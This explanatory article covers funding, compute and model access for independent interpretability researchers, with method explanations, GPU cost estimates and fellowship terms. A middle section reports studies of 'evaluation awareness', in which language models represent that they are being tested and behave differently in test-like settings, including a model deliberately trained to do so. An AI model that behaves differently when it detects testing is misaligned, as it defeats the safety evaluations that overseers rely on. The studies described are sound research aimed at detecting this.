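# Funding, Compute and Model Access for Independent Interpretability Researchers

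## What does an interpretability researcher need, and who works independently?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Explanation is needed because nobody writes the algorithm a network ends up using. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting algorithm (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

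Some of the companies that build these models employ interpretability teams with access to the models' internals. A good part of the field works elsewhere, at universities and nonprofits, on fellowships, or alone. These researchers are independent in the sense that they study a model without working for the company that built it. They need money to live on, computing power, and access to the model, which they get through a mix of fellowships, grants, credits, shared computing services and models that anyone can download. The main company fellowships pay for people and compute, but their advertised terms do not include access to the internals of the companies' own models.

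### What there is to look at

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. The weights are the numbers learned in training. Together with the architecture, they determine what the model computes, and they stay the same across prompts. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing a prompt, so they vary with the prompt.

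In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the layer's input activations, the attention block (Attn) moves information between tokens, and the MLP block transforms each token's information separately. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and observe the effect later in the model.

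At the end, the model converts its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into output probabilities and draws the next token from them. Chat apps show only the drawn token. A gradient measures how much an output would change if a given weight or activation changed slightly. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the network. A model's internals are its weights, activations and gradients.

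### Five methods

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts some property of the input from the activations at one layer. If it succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it. Probing only requires the ability to read activations.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen place, and measures how much the output changes. This requires reading and writing activations, and access to output probabilities makes the measurement much finer. A large model has too many places to test one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients.

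In steering, the researcher adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it generates text, for instance one that makes refusals more or less likely. The researcher usually has to read activations to find the direction, and must then modify them at every new token to apply it.

Sparse autoencoders answer a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large dictionary. Its encoder $E$ turns activations $h$ into feature strengths $z = E(h)$, its decoder $D$ turns them back, and training minimises the average of

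$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training an autoencoder requires activations from a large body of text. Researchers have published trained autoencoders for some open models, including Google's Gemma 2, and applying one of these requires only the activations being studied.

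An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's output on one input, and through which other features. In the version that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in most detail, researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate all the model's MLP blocks, hold the attention patterns fixed, and use gradients to compute how strongly each feature influences later ones. Researchers need gradients and activations from every layer, so in practice they need the weights. This is the most demanding of the five methods, and the imitation is only approximate, so the graph may cover just part of the mechanism.

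Barez and colleagues call an analysis "mechanistic" only if it both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. A probe alone does not meet that standard. This matters when researchers negotiate access, because a service that lets them read activations but not change them supports only weaker, non-causal claims.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outsiders' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means reading and changing the model's internals. A developer can offer it without handing over the weights, through an API (the interface through which a program reaches a hosted model). Grey-box access falls between the two and includes, for example, output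 probabilities and fine-tuning (further training on examples that the outsider supplies).

That scheme serves people who test models for dangerous capabilities. For interpretability, it helps to divide the upper end further, into using a model that someone else holds, having a copy of it, and having its training history.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an API | Replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Behavioural tests |
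| Output probabilities or fine-tuning through an API | Scores behind each token, or a retrained version of the model | Finer behavioural tests |
| Remote reading and editing of activations | Activations during a run, and the power to change them | Probing, patching, steering; sparse autoencoders if the host permits the volume |
| Downloaded weights | The whole model, gradients included | All five methods, given enough compute |
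| Weights with training data and checkpoints | Also the data and saved versions from during training | All five at successive stages of training, and tracing behaviour to data |

Charnock and colleagues report that AI companies frequently give even professional outside evaluators only black-box access (the top row of the table).

### One question at every level

A language model may represent in its activations that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This worries them because safety tests lose much of their value if a model behaves well only when the prompt looks like a test.

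A researcher with access only to a model's text can ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, or search its replies for remarks about tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, in *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*, doubt that asking directly will keep working with more advanced models, and note that the question itself adds an unwanted signal. Searching the replies can also fail, because a model can behave differently in tests without any detectable mention of them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to use a certain Python notation more often in test-like settings, then resampled its written reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. A 7% gap in its use of the notation remained between test-like and ordinary settings, and the same procedure left a gap of 65.3% in a smaller model.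 These were artificial cases, built to show the effect.

Output probabilities indicate what a model nearly wrote. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri appended the sentence "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and multiplied the probabilities the model assigned to the sentence's tokens. Aranguri evaluated this measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scoring one sample this way reached 0.79, compared with 0.75 for reading the text of 100 samples for explicit remarks about testing. Aranguri acknowledges that the measure depends on the model's readiness to put the thought into words. It also requires the probability of a sentence the researcher chooses, so an API that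 reports probabilities only for tokens the model produced would not be enough.

Fine-tuning through an API is less directly useful here. A researcher could probably train a closed model to have a test-dependent habit like the Montoya one, but would still see only the retrained model's outputs.

To find out whether the information is there regardless of the words, somebody has to read activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did so on six downloadable models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They began with 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, along the lines of "You are talking to a real user" against "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations:

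$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl(a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\bigr)$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$, and $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the ordinary and the test version of pair $i$. The position of a new prompt along this direction is its probe score. At the best layer the score separated benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The models' text gave little sign of it: a judge graded 3,000 replies per model for awareness of testing, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored zero. Nor did the probe score predict which prompts would draw a remark. In four of the six models its correlation with the judge's grade was weaker than what random directions achieved.

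Steering gave a clearer result. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test side, the average grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by up to about 1.5 in one model (Qwen3-8B) and by 0.7 and 0.2 in two others. A fourth model gave empty replies at many settings. The direction therefore influences what these models write, but it may represent the topic of evaluation rather than "I am being tested", because it was built from prompts that mention evaluators. Benchmark questions also differ from chat messages in subject, style and length. Heidari and colleagues say their 16 pairs hold those things constant, which helps, but they also cite a warning from another 2026 study that probes of this type can respond to the format of a prompt.

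A remote service that read and edited activations could in principle have hosted all of this work, but researchers who have the weights don't need to ask a provider for access. Heidari and colleagues made 3,374 steering runs across layers, strengths and model versions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the paper behind Nguyen's poster, reports 480 probes on one model, from six datasets and 80 layers. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, compared 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest, and found that evaluation awareness grew with size along a regular curve. Each of these studies used models that the researchers could download.

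Finding out where the representation comes from requires training data and checkpoints, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its Olmo models. Heidari and colleagues found that the base model, which has had only its initial training on text, already separated tests from conversations. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, then shifted the direction, and later stages left it almost unchanged.

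Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, counted remarks about testing in the model's reasoning on 444 safety prompts at different stages of training. Such remarks appeared in about 1.2% of the base model's reasoning. The share rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. The public data explain part of this pattern. On 6,735 prompts used in both fine-tuning and preference training, 21% of the fine-tuning answers contained such remarks, compared with 8% of the preferred answers. The developers did not release the answers the model generated during reinforcement learning, so the same comparison isn't possible for that stage. Bharadwaj and Kirk doubt that the finding applies to the strongest commercial models, which are trained differently.

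Open data also let researchers re-run part of a model's training. In *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a group publishing as cbai-eval-awareness repeated the first 100 steps of the fine-tuning from the public recipe to obtain intermediate versions for the same line of research.

### Using a model and studying one

Heidari and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a closed model from OpenAI, to grade replies in a study of six other models. Aranguri likewise used GPT-5.4 to grade text and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help generate test prompts in a study of Kimi. Other researchers use language models to describe the features that sparse autoencoders find.

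A model used as an assistant only has to return text, so API credits (prepaid use of a company's hosted models) cover this work fully. Studying the model itself requires access to its internals, which credits don't provide. A researcher with any amount of GPT-5.4 credit still can't train a probe on GPT-5.4 unless OpenAI exposes its activations. Naming a closed model in a paper's methods section therefore doesn't show that the researchers had access to its internals. Using a closed model also has a scientific drawback, and Heidari and colleagues list their reliance on a single judge among their study's limitations.

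### Who works independently, and with what

Independent researchers fall into four groups. Unaffiliated researchers live on savings, other work or a personal grant. Fellows receive a stipend for a fixed term and usually have a mentor. University researchers, from doctoral students to professors, have a salary or studentship and access to whatever machines their department can share. Nonprofit staff draw a salary that their organisation must fund through donations or contracts.

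People in these groups work with each other and with company staff. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from the nonprofits EleutherAI and FAR AI, and from MIT and Tel Aviv University, and one author lists the fellowship programme MATS as an affiliation. Some researchers don't fit any of the four groups. Aranguri, for example, works outside the firm that built Kimi, but for another company, the interpretability firm Goodfire.

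Independent interpretability researchers all need income to live on, compute and model access, and they can have any one of these without the others. Model access without compute is the most common case, since anyone can download an open-weight model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 processors, because its 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 810 gigabytes. They estimated that buying the processors would cost about $300,000, not including servers. Researchers can rent processors instead, but they still need a budget for it.

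Salaried researchers can also run short of compute. Heidari and colleagues work at Mila, a large research institute in Montreal, and had access to H100s, but they still cut the steering experiment from six models to four for lack of compute.

Conversely, a researcher can have compute but no access to the model. Solaiman and colleagues note that outsiders cannot run GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their own hardware because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights, so extra processors don't help a researcher probe these models. Even when companies give outsiders early access, the time can be short. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

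## How much compute does interpretability research take?

### Memory

Before running a model, a researcher has to load its weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs). The weights take up

$$M = N \times b$$

bytes, where $N$ is the number of weights, also called parameters, and $b$ is the number of bytes per weight. Developers usually publish weights at 16-bit precision, which means 2 bytes each. On processors with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, the rule gives:

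| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11, in practice 16 |

The last row rises to 16 because providers typically rent H100s in machines of eight, so a researcher who needs eleven has to rent two machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) treats a model of about 70 billion weights as the largest that a lab with 80 GB processors can study without special effort. To study a larger model, a researcher must split it across machines and rewrite the experiment to work with the split, unless a shared service hosts the model.

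The rule does not include memory for activations. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, saving the residual stream after every layer for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 0.26 GB. A batch of a hundred such prompts takes 26 GB, more than the weights of the 9-billion-parameter model. Computing gradients takes more memory still, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer.

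Researchers can round the weights of the 405-billion-parameter model to 8 bits each, which shrinks it to 405 GB so that it fits on six processors. But rounding changes the model slightly, so a careful researcher would check the main findings at the original precision.

### What a budget buys

A researcher with $15,000 to spend on compute in a month can buy 6,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) at $2.50 each. This is enough to run eight GPUs all month, or to run the 405-billion-parameter model, which needs sixteen GPUs, for 375 hours.

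By late 2026, however, $2.50 was too low for anyone renting by the hour. The consultancy IntuitionLabs checked providers' price lists on October 10 and found that Runpod and Lambda both charged $3.99 an hour for an H100, up from $3.29 at Runpod in August. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, charged $6.88 on demand and $5.97 for capacity booked and paid for in advance.

| Price per H100-hour | GPU-hours for $15,000 | Time on 8 processors | Time on 16 processors |
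|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (illustration) | 6,000 | 31 days | 16 days |
| $3.99 (Runpod, Lambda) | 3,759 | 20 days | 10 days |
| $5.97 (AWS, prepaid) | 2,513 | 13 days | 7 days |
| $6.88 (AWS, on demand) | 2,180 | 11 days | 6 days |

GPUs cost less per hour on long contracts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The $2.50 figure is therefore close to what a company would pay if it committed for a year, which someone on a grant of a few months can't easily do. SemiAnalysis also found that on-demand capacity was sold out across all types of GPU in early 2026, so some researchers who could afford GPUs may have had to wait for them.

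### Why probes are cheap and feature dictionaries are not

Running a model over text takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token:

$$C \approx 2NT$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and $4 \times 10^{14}$ is a reasonable guess at what it sustains in practice.

Collecting the activations to train a probe on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, takes $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or about 45 seconds on one processor. An ordinary computer can then fit the classifier. Activation patching needs one run of the model for each place tested, so testing every layer and token position of a 100-token prompt in a 42-layer model takes 4,200 runs, or about 20 seconds on the same processor. Real experiments take longer because code rarely keeps a processor fully busy, but on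 small models both methods cost a few dollars.

Steering also takes little compute per run. It takes more than probing because the model has to generate replies one token at a time, which uses the processor inefficiently. The total compute depends on the number of runs, which is why Heidari and colleagues had to cut back their steering experiment.

Sparse autoencoders need far more text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's autoencoders for the open-weight Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. By the formula above, passing 8 billion tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 H100-hours just to produce the activations.

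Training the autoencoder itself then takes about six operations per weight per token. An autoencoder with 65,536 features that reads activations 4,096 numbers wide has about 540 million weights, so training it on 8 billion tokens takes a further 18 H100-hours. That is manageable for one layer, but Lieberum and colleagues covered three places in each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At 18 H100-hours for each of the 126 places, one set of autoencoders would take almost 2,300 H100-hours, and they trained several sets with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

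Storage grows in the same way. Saving the activations of one layer takes

$$\text{bytes} = T \times d \times b$$

where $d$ is the width of the activations. For a billion tokens, a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to about 8 TB. Lieberum and colleagues used eight times as many tokens and 4 bytes per number, and needed about 110 TB for a single place in Gemma 2 9B.

Lieberum and colleagues stored activations so they would not have to run the language model again for every new autoencoder. By their calculation, keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. The disks must be fast, because training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gigabyte per second. A researcher without such disks can generate activations during training and discard them after use. Lieberum and colleagues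 prefer this method when disk space is limited or when the researcher knows the exact training settings beforehand. It works poorly for exploratory research, where the settings keep changing.

### What single projects report

Some recent papers report how many GPU-hours their training runs took. The runs in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) and *CLT-Forge* (2026) cover a range of sizes. Two of the three papers trained transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Transcoders imitate MLP blocks and are used for attribution graphs. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all the blocks together.

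| What was trained | GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, one layer | about 3 (H200) | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
| Transcoders, all layers of Gemma 3 4B | about 28 (H200) | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer of Qwen3-1.7B | 116 (A100) | *Teach the Way It Thinks* |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 (A100) | *Teach the Way It Thinks* |
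| Cross-layer transcoder, GPT-2 | 41 (H100) | *CLT-Forge* |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Llama-3.2-1B | 141 (H100) | *CLT-Forge* |

The A100 is older and slower than the H100, and the H200 is an H100 with more memory, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the GPU-hours needed for a single layer vary by a factor of a hundred. The amount of text and the size of the dictionary explain part of this, but not the threefold gap between the two autoencoders in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, which used the same text and the same ratio of features to activation width on models of similar size. An applicant estimating a budget from someone else's paper should leave a wide margin.

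Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute because they need many decoders. A feature in one layer can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, compared with $L$ for separate transcoders. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, that is 136 decoders. With the settings in *CLT-Forge*, the transcoder has about 20 billion weights, more than fifteen times as many as Llama itself. The run still cost only about $560 at $3.99 an hour. It used 307 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest number used in Gemma Scope, and the trained transcoder explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

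The compute for a single run is also a poor guide to the compute for a whole project. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports its compute in unusual detail. One transcoder took three hours to train, but repeated runs with different settings on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 H200-hours, and similar searches for a second type of transcoder took another 225 to 350. Training on all layers five times took 140. Evaluations took about 230 more, including 75 for saving activations for probes and 65 for tracing circuits. The total is between 900 and 1,000 H200-hours, around 300 times the compute for the single run. The project also made at least 50,000 calls to Claude as a judge, which a researcher would pay for with API credits.

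### What the large feature suites cost

A feature suite is a published set of autoencoders or transcoders covering many layers of a model. Companies have produced the largest suites, and they vary in how much they disclose about the compute they used.

Gemma Scope is the best-documented project. Its main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024), in its announcement, put the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. The project also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

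At $3.99 per H100-hour, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute would cost about $175,000. OpenAI gave the training compute as about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so a fifth is about $6 \times 10^{22}$, or some 44,000 H100-hours at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. A researcher spending $15,000 a month would need almost a year to cover the cost. An outsider would probably pay more, because Lieberum and colleagues worked at 32-bit precision, which is slower on an H100, and because the estimate leaves out storage and engineers' time.

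Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original *Gemma Scope*, and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The announcement doesn't give a compute figure.

Even in *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had to limit the most compute-intensive part of the project, training cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. Their code skips inactive features, so the arithmetic grows roughly in line with the number of layers instead of its square. The number of weights still grows with the square, and they had to spread the decoders over many processors. To shorten training, they started each multi-layer model from single-layer ones they had already trained.

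Alibaba published two suites in 2026 for its own Qwen models. The first, the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), provides autoencoders for every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion weights. The team describes its training method but doesn't report GPU-hours, token count or storage. It trained the autoencoders on Alibaba's private pretraining data, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work exactly even with enough compute.

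He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, built the second suite using public text and 14 Nvidia H20 processors, a modest cluster but more than most academics can use. This was enough to cover every layer of two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, but they had finished only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-weight model, at one place per layer. They say that training and evaluating such collections takes a lot of compute, but they don't report how long the processors ran.

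### What academics have

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, apparently the one by Khandelwal and colleagues. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100s running continuously would supply about 2,900 GPU-hours a month, which would cost about $11,500 to rent at $3.99 per GPU-hour. Their 320 GB of memory would comfortably hold a 70-billion-parameter model but not a 405-billion-parameter one. However, many university GPUs are older than the H100, and colleagues often share them.

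More recently, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. The median matches the earlier survey, but the two figures measure different things, since a count of accepted papers excludes researchers who abandoned projects for lack of GPUs. Industry dominated the group with the most computing power.

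*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers that reported more GPUs tended to receive somewhat more citations, but computing power explained little of the difference in citations between papers. This is encouraging for people with small budgets, but it is a correlation across a whole field in which many papers need little compute, and many of the papers didn't report their GPUs. Neither study looks at interpretability separately.

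Access also differs between universities. Publicly funded national computing centres in the United States are meant to help researchers whose own institutions lack machines. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that people at R1 universities, the American category for the highest level of research activity, made up about 71% of their users between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

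### Is one processor enough?

Much interpretability work needs only one good GPU if somebody else has already trained the features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) analysed ready-made transcoders from Gemma Scope on a single A100 with 40 GB of memory. Running the model over 24 million tokens took about 5 GPU-hours. The method saves only active features, so it needed about 12 GB of storage per layer. Storing full 4,096-dimensional activations for the same number of tokens would take about 200 GB.

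Analysing 1,000 features then took about 8 GPU-hours, and examining their effects on 15 possible next tokens took another 12. The whole analysis would cost around $100 even at the H100's price. Compute grows in proportion to the number of features, so analysing all 16,000 features of one layer would take about 130 GPU-hours, not including any study of next tokens.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), which studies how a model decides whether to use an external tool such as a search engine, shows that a claim to need only one processor can be accurate but incomplete. With the transcoders provided, a reader can reproduce the paper's other experiments on one 96 GB workstation card. Training those transcoders took about 800 GPU-hours, including debugging, on Nvidia's B200, a newer and faster processor than the H100. That is equivalent to running one B200 continuously for about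 33 days.

Researchers who can't afford many processors can partly compensate by running one for longer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used 900 to 1,000 H200-hours, which would take a single H200 about six weeks. That is possible within a doctorate, but hard within a fellowship of a few months, where a mistake found in the fifth week could end the project. The computation for Gemma Scope would take one H100 about five years.

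Researchers can't make up for too little GPU memory by running a job for longer. The largest model that Heidari and colleagues probed has 49 billion weights, which take up 98 GB at 16 bits, so it doesn't fit on one 80 GB H100. Researchers with a single 80 GB card can work at 16 bits with models of up to roughly 35 billion weights, though the largest of these leave little room for activations.

Researchers who need to train their own autoencoders may be able to use much less text than the big suites did. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared autoencoders for Qwen3-8B trained on between 5 and 500 million tokens. One measure was how much of its predictive performance the model kept when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, which was 98.4% with 5 million randomly chosen training tokens and 98.9% with 500 million. Storing one layer's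 activations would take about 41 GB for 5 million tokens and 4.1 TB for 500 million, so the smaller set would fit on a laptop's disk.

The paper's subtitle includes the warning that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Two autoencoders can preserve the model's predictions equally well but divide its activations into different features. A researcher who only wants a feature that steers the model can probably accept this, but one who claims a feature is part of how the model works should train several autoencoders and check that the feature reappears, which uses up some of the compute saved.

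## What do the fellowships offer, and on what terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a fellowship for people outside the company. The nonprofit MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) runs a third, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, government institutes and other nonprofits. All three support research on AI safety, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities and finding ways to supervise them. Anthropic and MATS list interpretability among their subjects. OpenAI's list of priority areas doesn't name it, but ends with "among others".

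In its listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reported the same amounts for the autumn cohort.

OpenAI's sums are less certain. OpenAI (2026) promised a monthly stipend and compute support when it announced its fellowship in April, but gave no amounts. Scholars World, a site that lists scholarships, gives $3,850 a week and up to about $15,000 a month for compute, in wording that appears to come from OpenAI's application form. Anthropic's fellowship offers the same amounts and has some similar eligibility wording, so the site might have mixed up the two programmes. But the site also names 16 possible OpenAI mentors, and both companies use Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, to handle applications, so it is quite plausible that the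 two programmes have similar forms and offer similar sums.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | MATS, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months, extension possible | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 or 12 months |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week (Scholars World) | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |
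| Compute | About $15,000 a month | Up to about $15,000 a month (Scholars World) | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks |
| Mentoring | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI staff | At least an hour a week with a mentor, plus a research manager |
| Place | Berkeley or London; remote within the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or remote | Berkeley or London; remote in some cases |
| Eligibility | Fluent Python; permission to work in the US, UK or Canada | No specific credentials; references | Aged 18 or over; any nationality |
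| Required output | A public output, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | Usually a research plan and a symposium presentation |
| Model access | "Primarily" open-source models and public APIs | API credits; no internal system access | None specified |

### What the money buys

Anthropic pays fellows more per week than it did at first, but for a shorter time. In its December 2024 launch post, Anthropic offered $2,100 a week for six months and a shared research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month. That came to roughly $55,000 in stipend and $60,000 for research, which had to cover compute, human data (paying people to label or judge examples) and other costs. Under the 2026 terms, a fellow gets about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 for compute over four months.

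Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain and 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada. At recent exchange rates, the British and Canadian stipends are each worth roughly a fifth less than the American one.

OpenAI's programme runs for 21 weeks, so its fellows would receive about $81,000 if the weekly figure is right. A MATS fellow receives $19,200 in cash over 12 weeks, but MATS also pays for housing, which would otherwise take a good part of the stipend in Berkeley or London.

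MATS has changed its compute budget with each recent cohort. It offered $12,000 for the whole programme for summer 2026 and $8,000 a month for autumn. For winter 2027, it raised the limit to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and kept it at $8,000 on the others. The totals below count a month as four weeks, as MATS does when it converts its winter stipend of $1,600 a week into $6,400 a month. The last column again assumes $3.99 per H100-hour.

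| MATS cohort | Length | Compute in total | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $12,000 | 3,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $20,000 | 5,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | up to $24,000 | 6,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | up to $48,000 | 12,000 |

The budget for a technical fellow has grown as much as fourfold within a year. Higher prices explain little of the increase, since GPU rents rose far less. But the winter figures are maximums, so some fellows may receive less.

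Even the summer budget would have paid for a substantial interpretability project. A fellow who rented eight processors at once could do all the computation for *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, including repeated runs, in about five days. The budgets are still too small for large feature suites. An Anthropic fellow's $60,000 buys about 15,000 H100-hours, roughly a third of what Gemma Scope would take.

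After the 12 weeks, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month and continued compute. MATS accepts about 80% of these applications, based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work (MATS, 2026). Extensions make up about 60% of the time that fellows spend in the programme.

MATS has opened a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers. It offers residents $155,000 to $285,000 and provides as much compute as the research needs, with no cap set in advance. This would suit a project such as training a large set of autoencoders, which a four-month budget can't cover. MATS will take at most 30 residents a year and expects applicants to have a substantial body of work already.

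### Mentors and projects

At Anthropic, each fellow chooses a project from ideas pitched by mentors and shapes it with the mentor. Anthropic wants the projects to fit its research priorities and produce public output. In 2024 it described weekly research meetings, with Slack conversations in between. In its 2026 listing, it again offers direct mentorship but doesn't say how often mentors and fellows meet.

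The Anthropic Fellows Program has grown much wider, and interpretability is one area within it. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the January 2027 cohort: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Anthropic listed model internals and mechanistic interpretability under its safety programme for the 2026 cohorts, so an interpretability researcher would normally apply to the safety track.

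MATS divides its programme into tracks and the tracks into streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. A fellow usually works on an independent project, which they define with their mentor in the first weeks. In its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS promises at least an hour a week with a mentor. Mentors vary in how much direction they give, and some concentrate on the overall question while others go into technical detail. Fellows also work with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps when a project stalls, gives feedback on plans and can assist with grant applications.

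The fellowships require different outputs, which matters for riskier work. OpenAI expects a substantial research output by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author, and now describes the goal as a public output. MATS has traditionally asked for a research plan midway and a presentation at the end. A fellow whose autoencoders prove uninformative can still present that result at a symposium, though their extension review may go less well.

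### What access to models do they promise?

None of the three programmes promises access to the activations, gradients or weights of a closed model.

Anthropic said in its launch post that all projects would use publicly available APIs and open-source models. In the 2026 listing, it softened this to say that fellows will "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs. That wording allows exceptions, but Anthropic doesn't say what they might be or how a fellow would ask for one, so an applicant can't plan a project around them.

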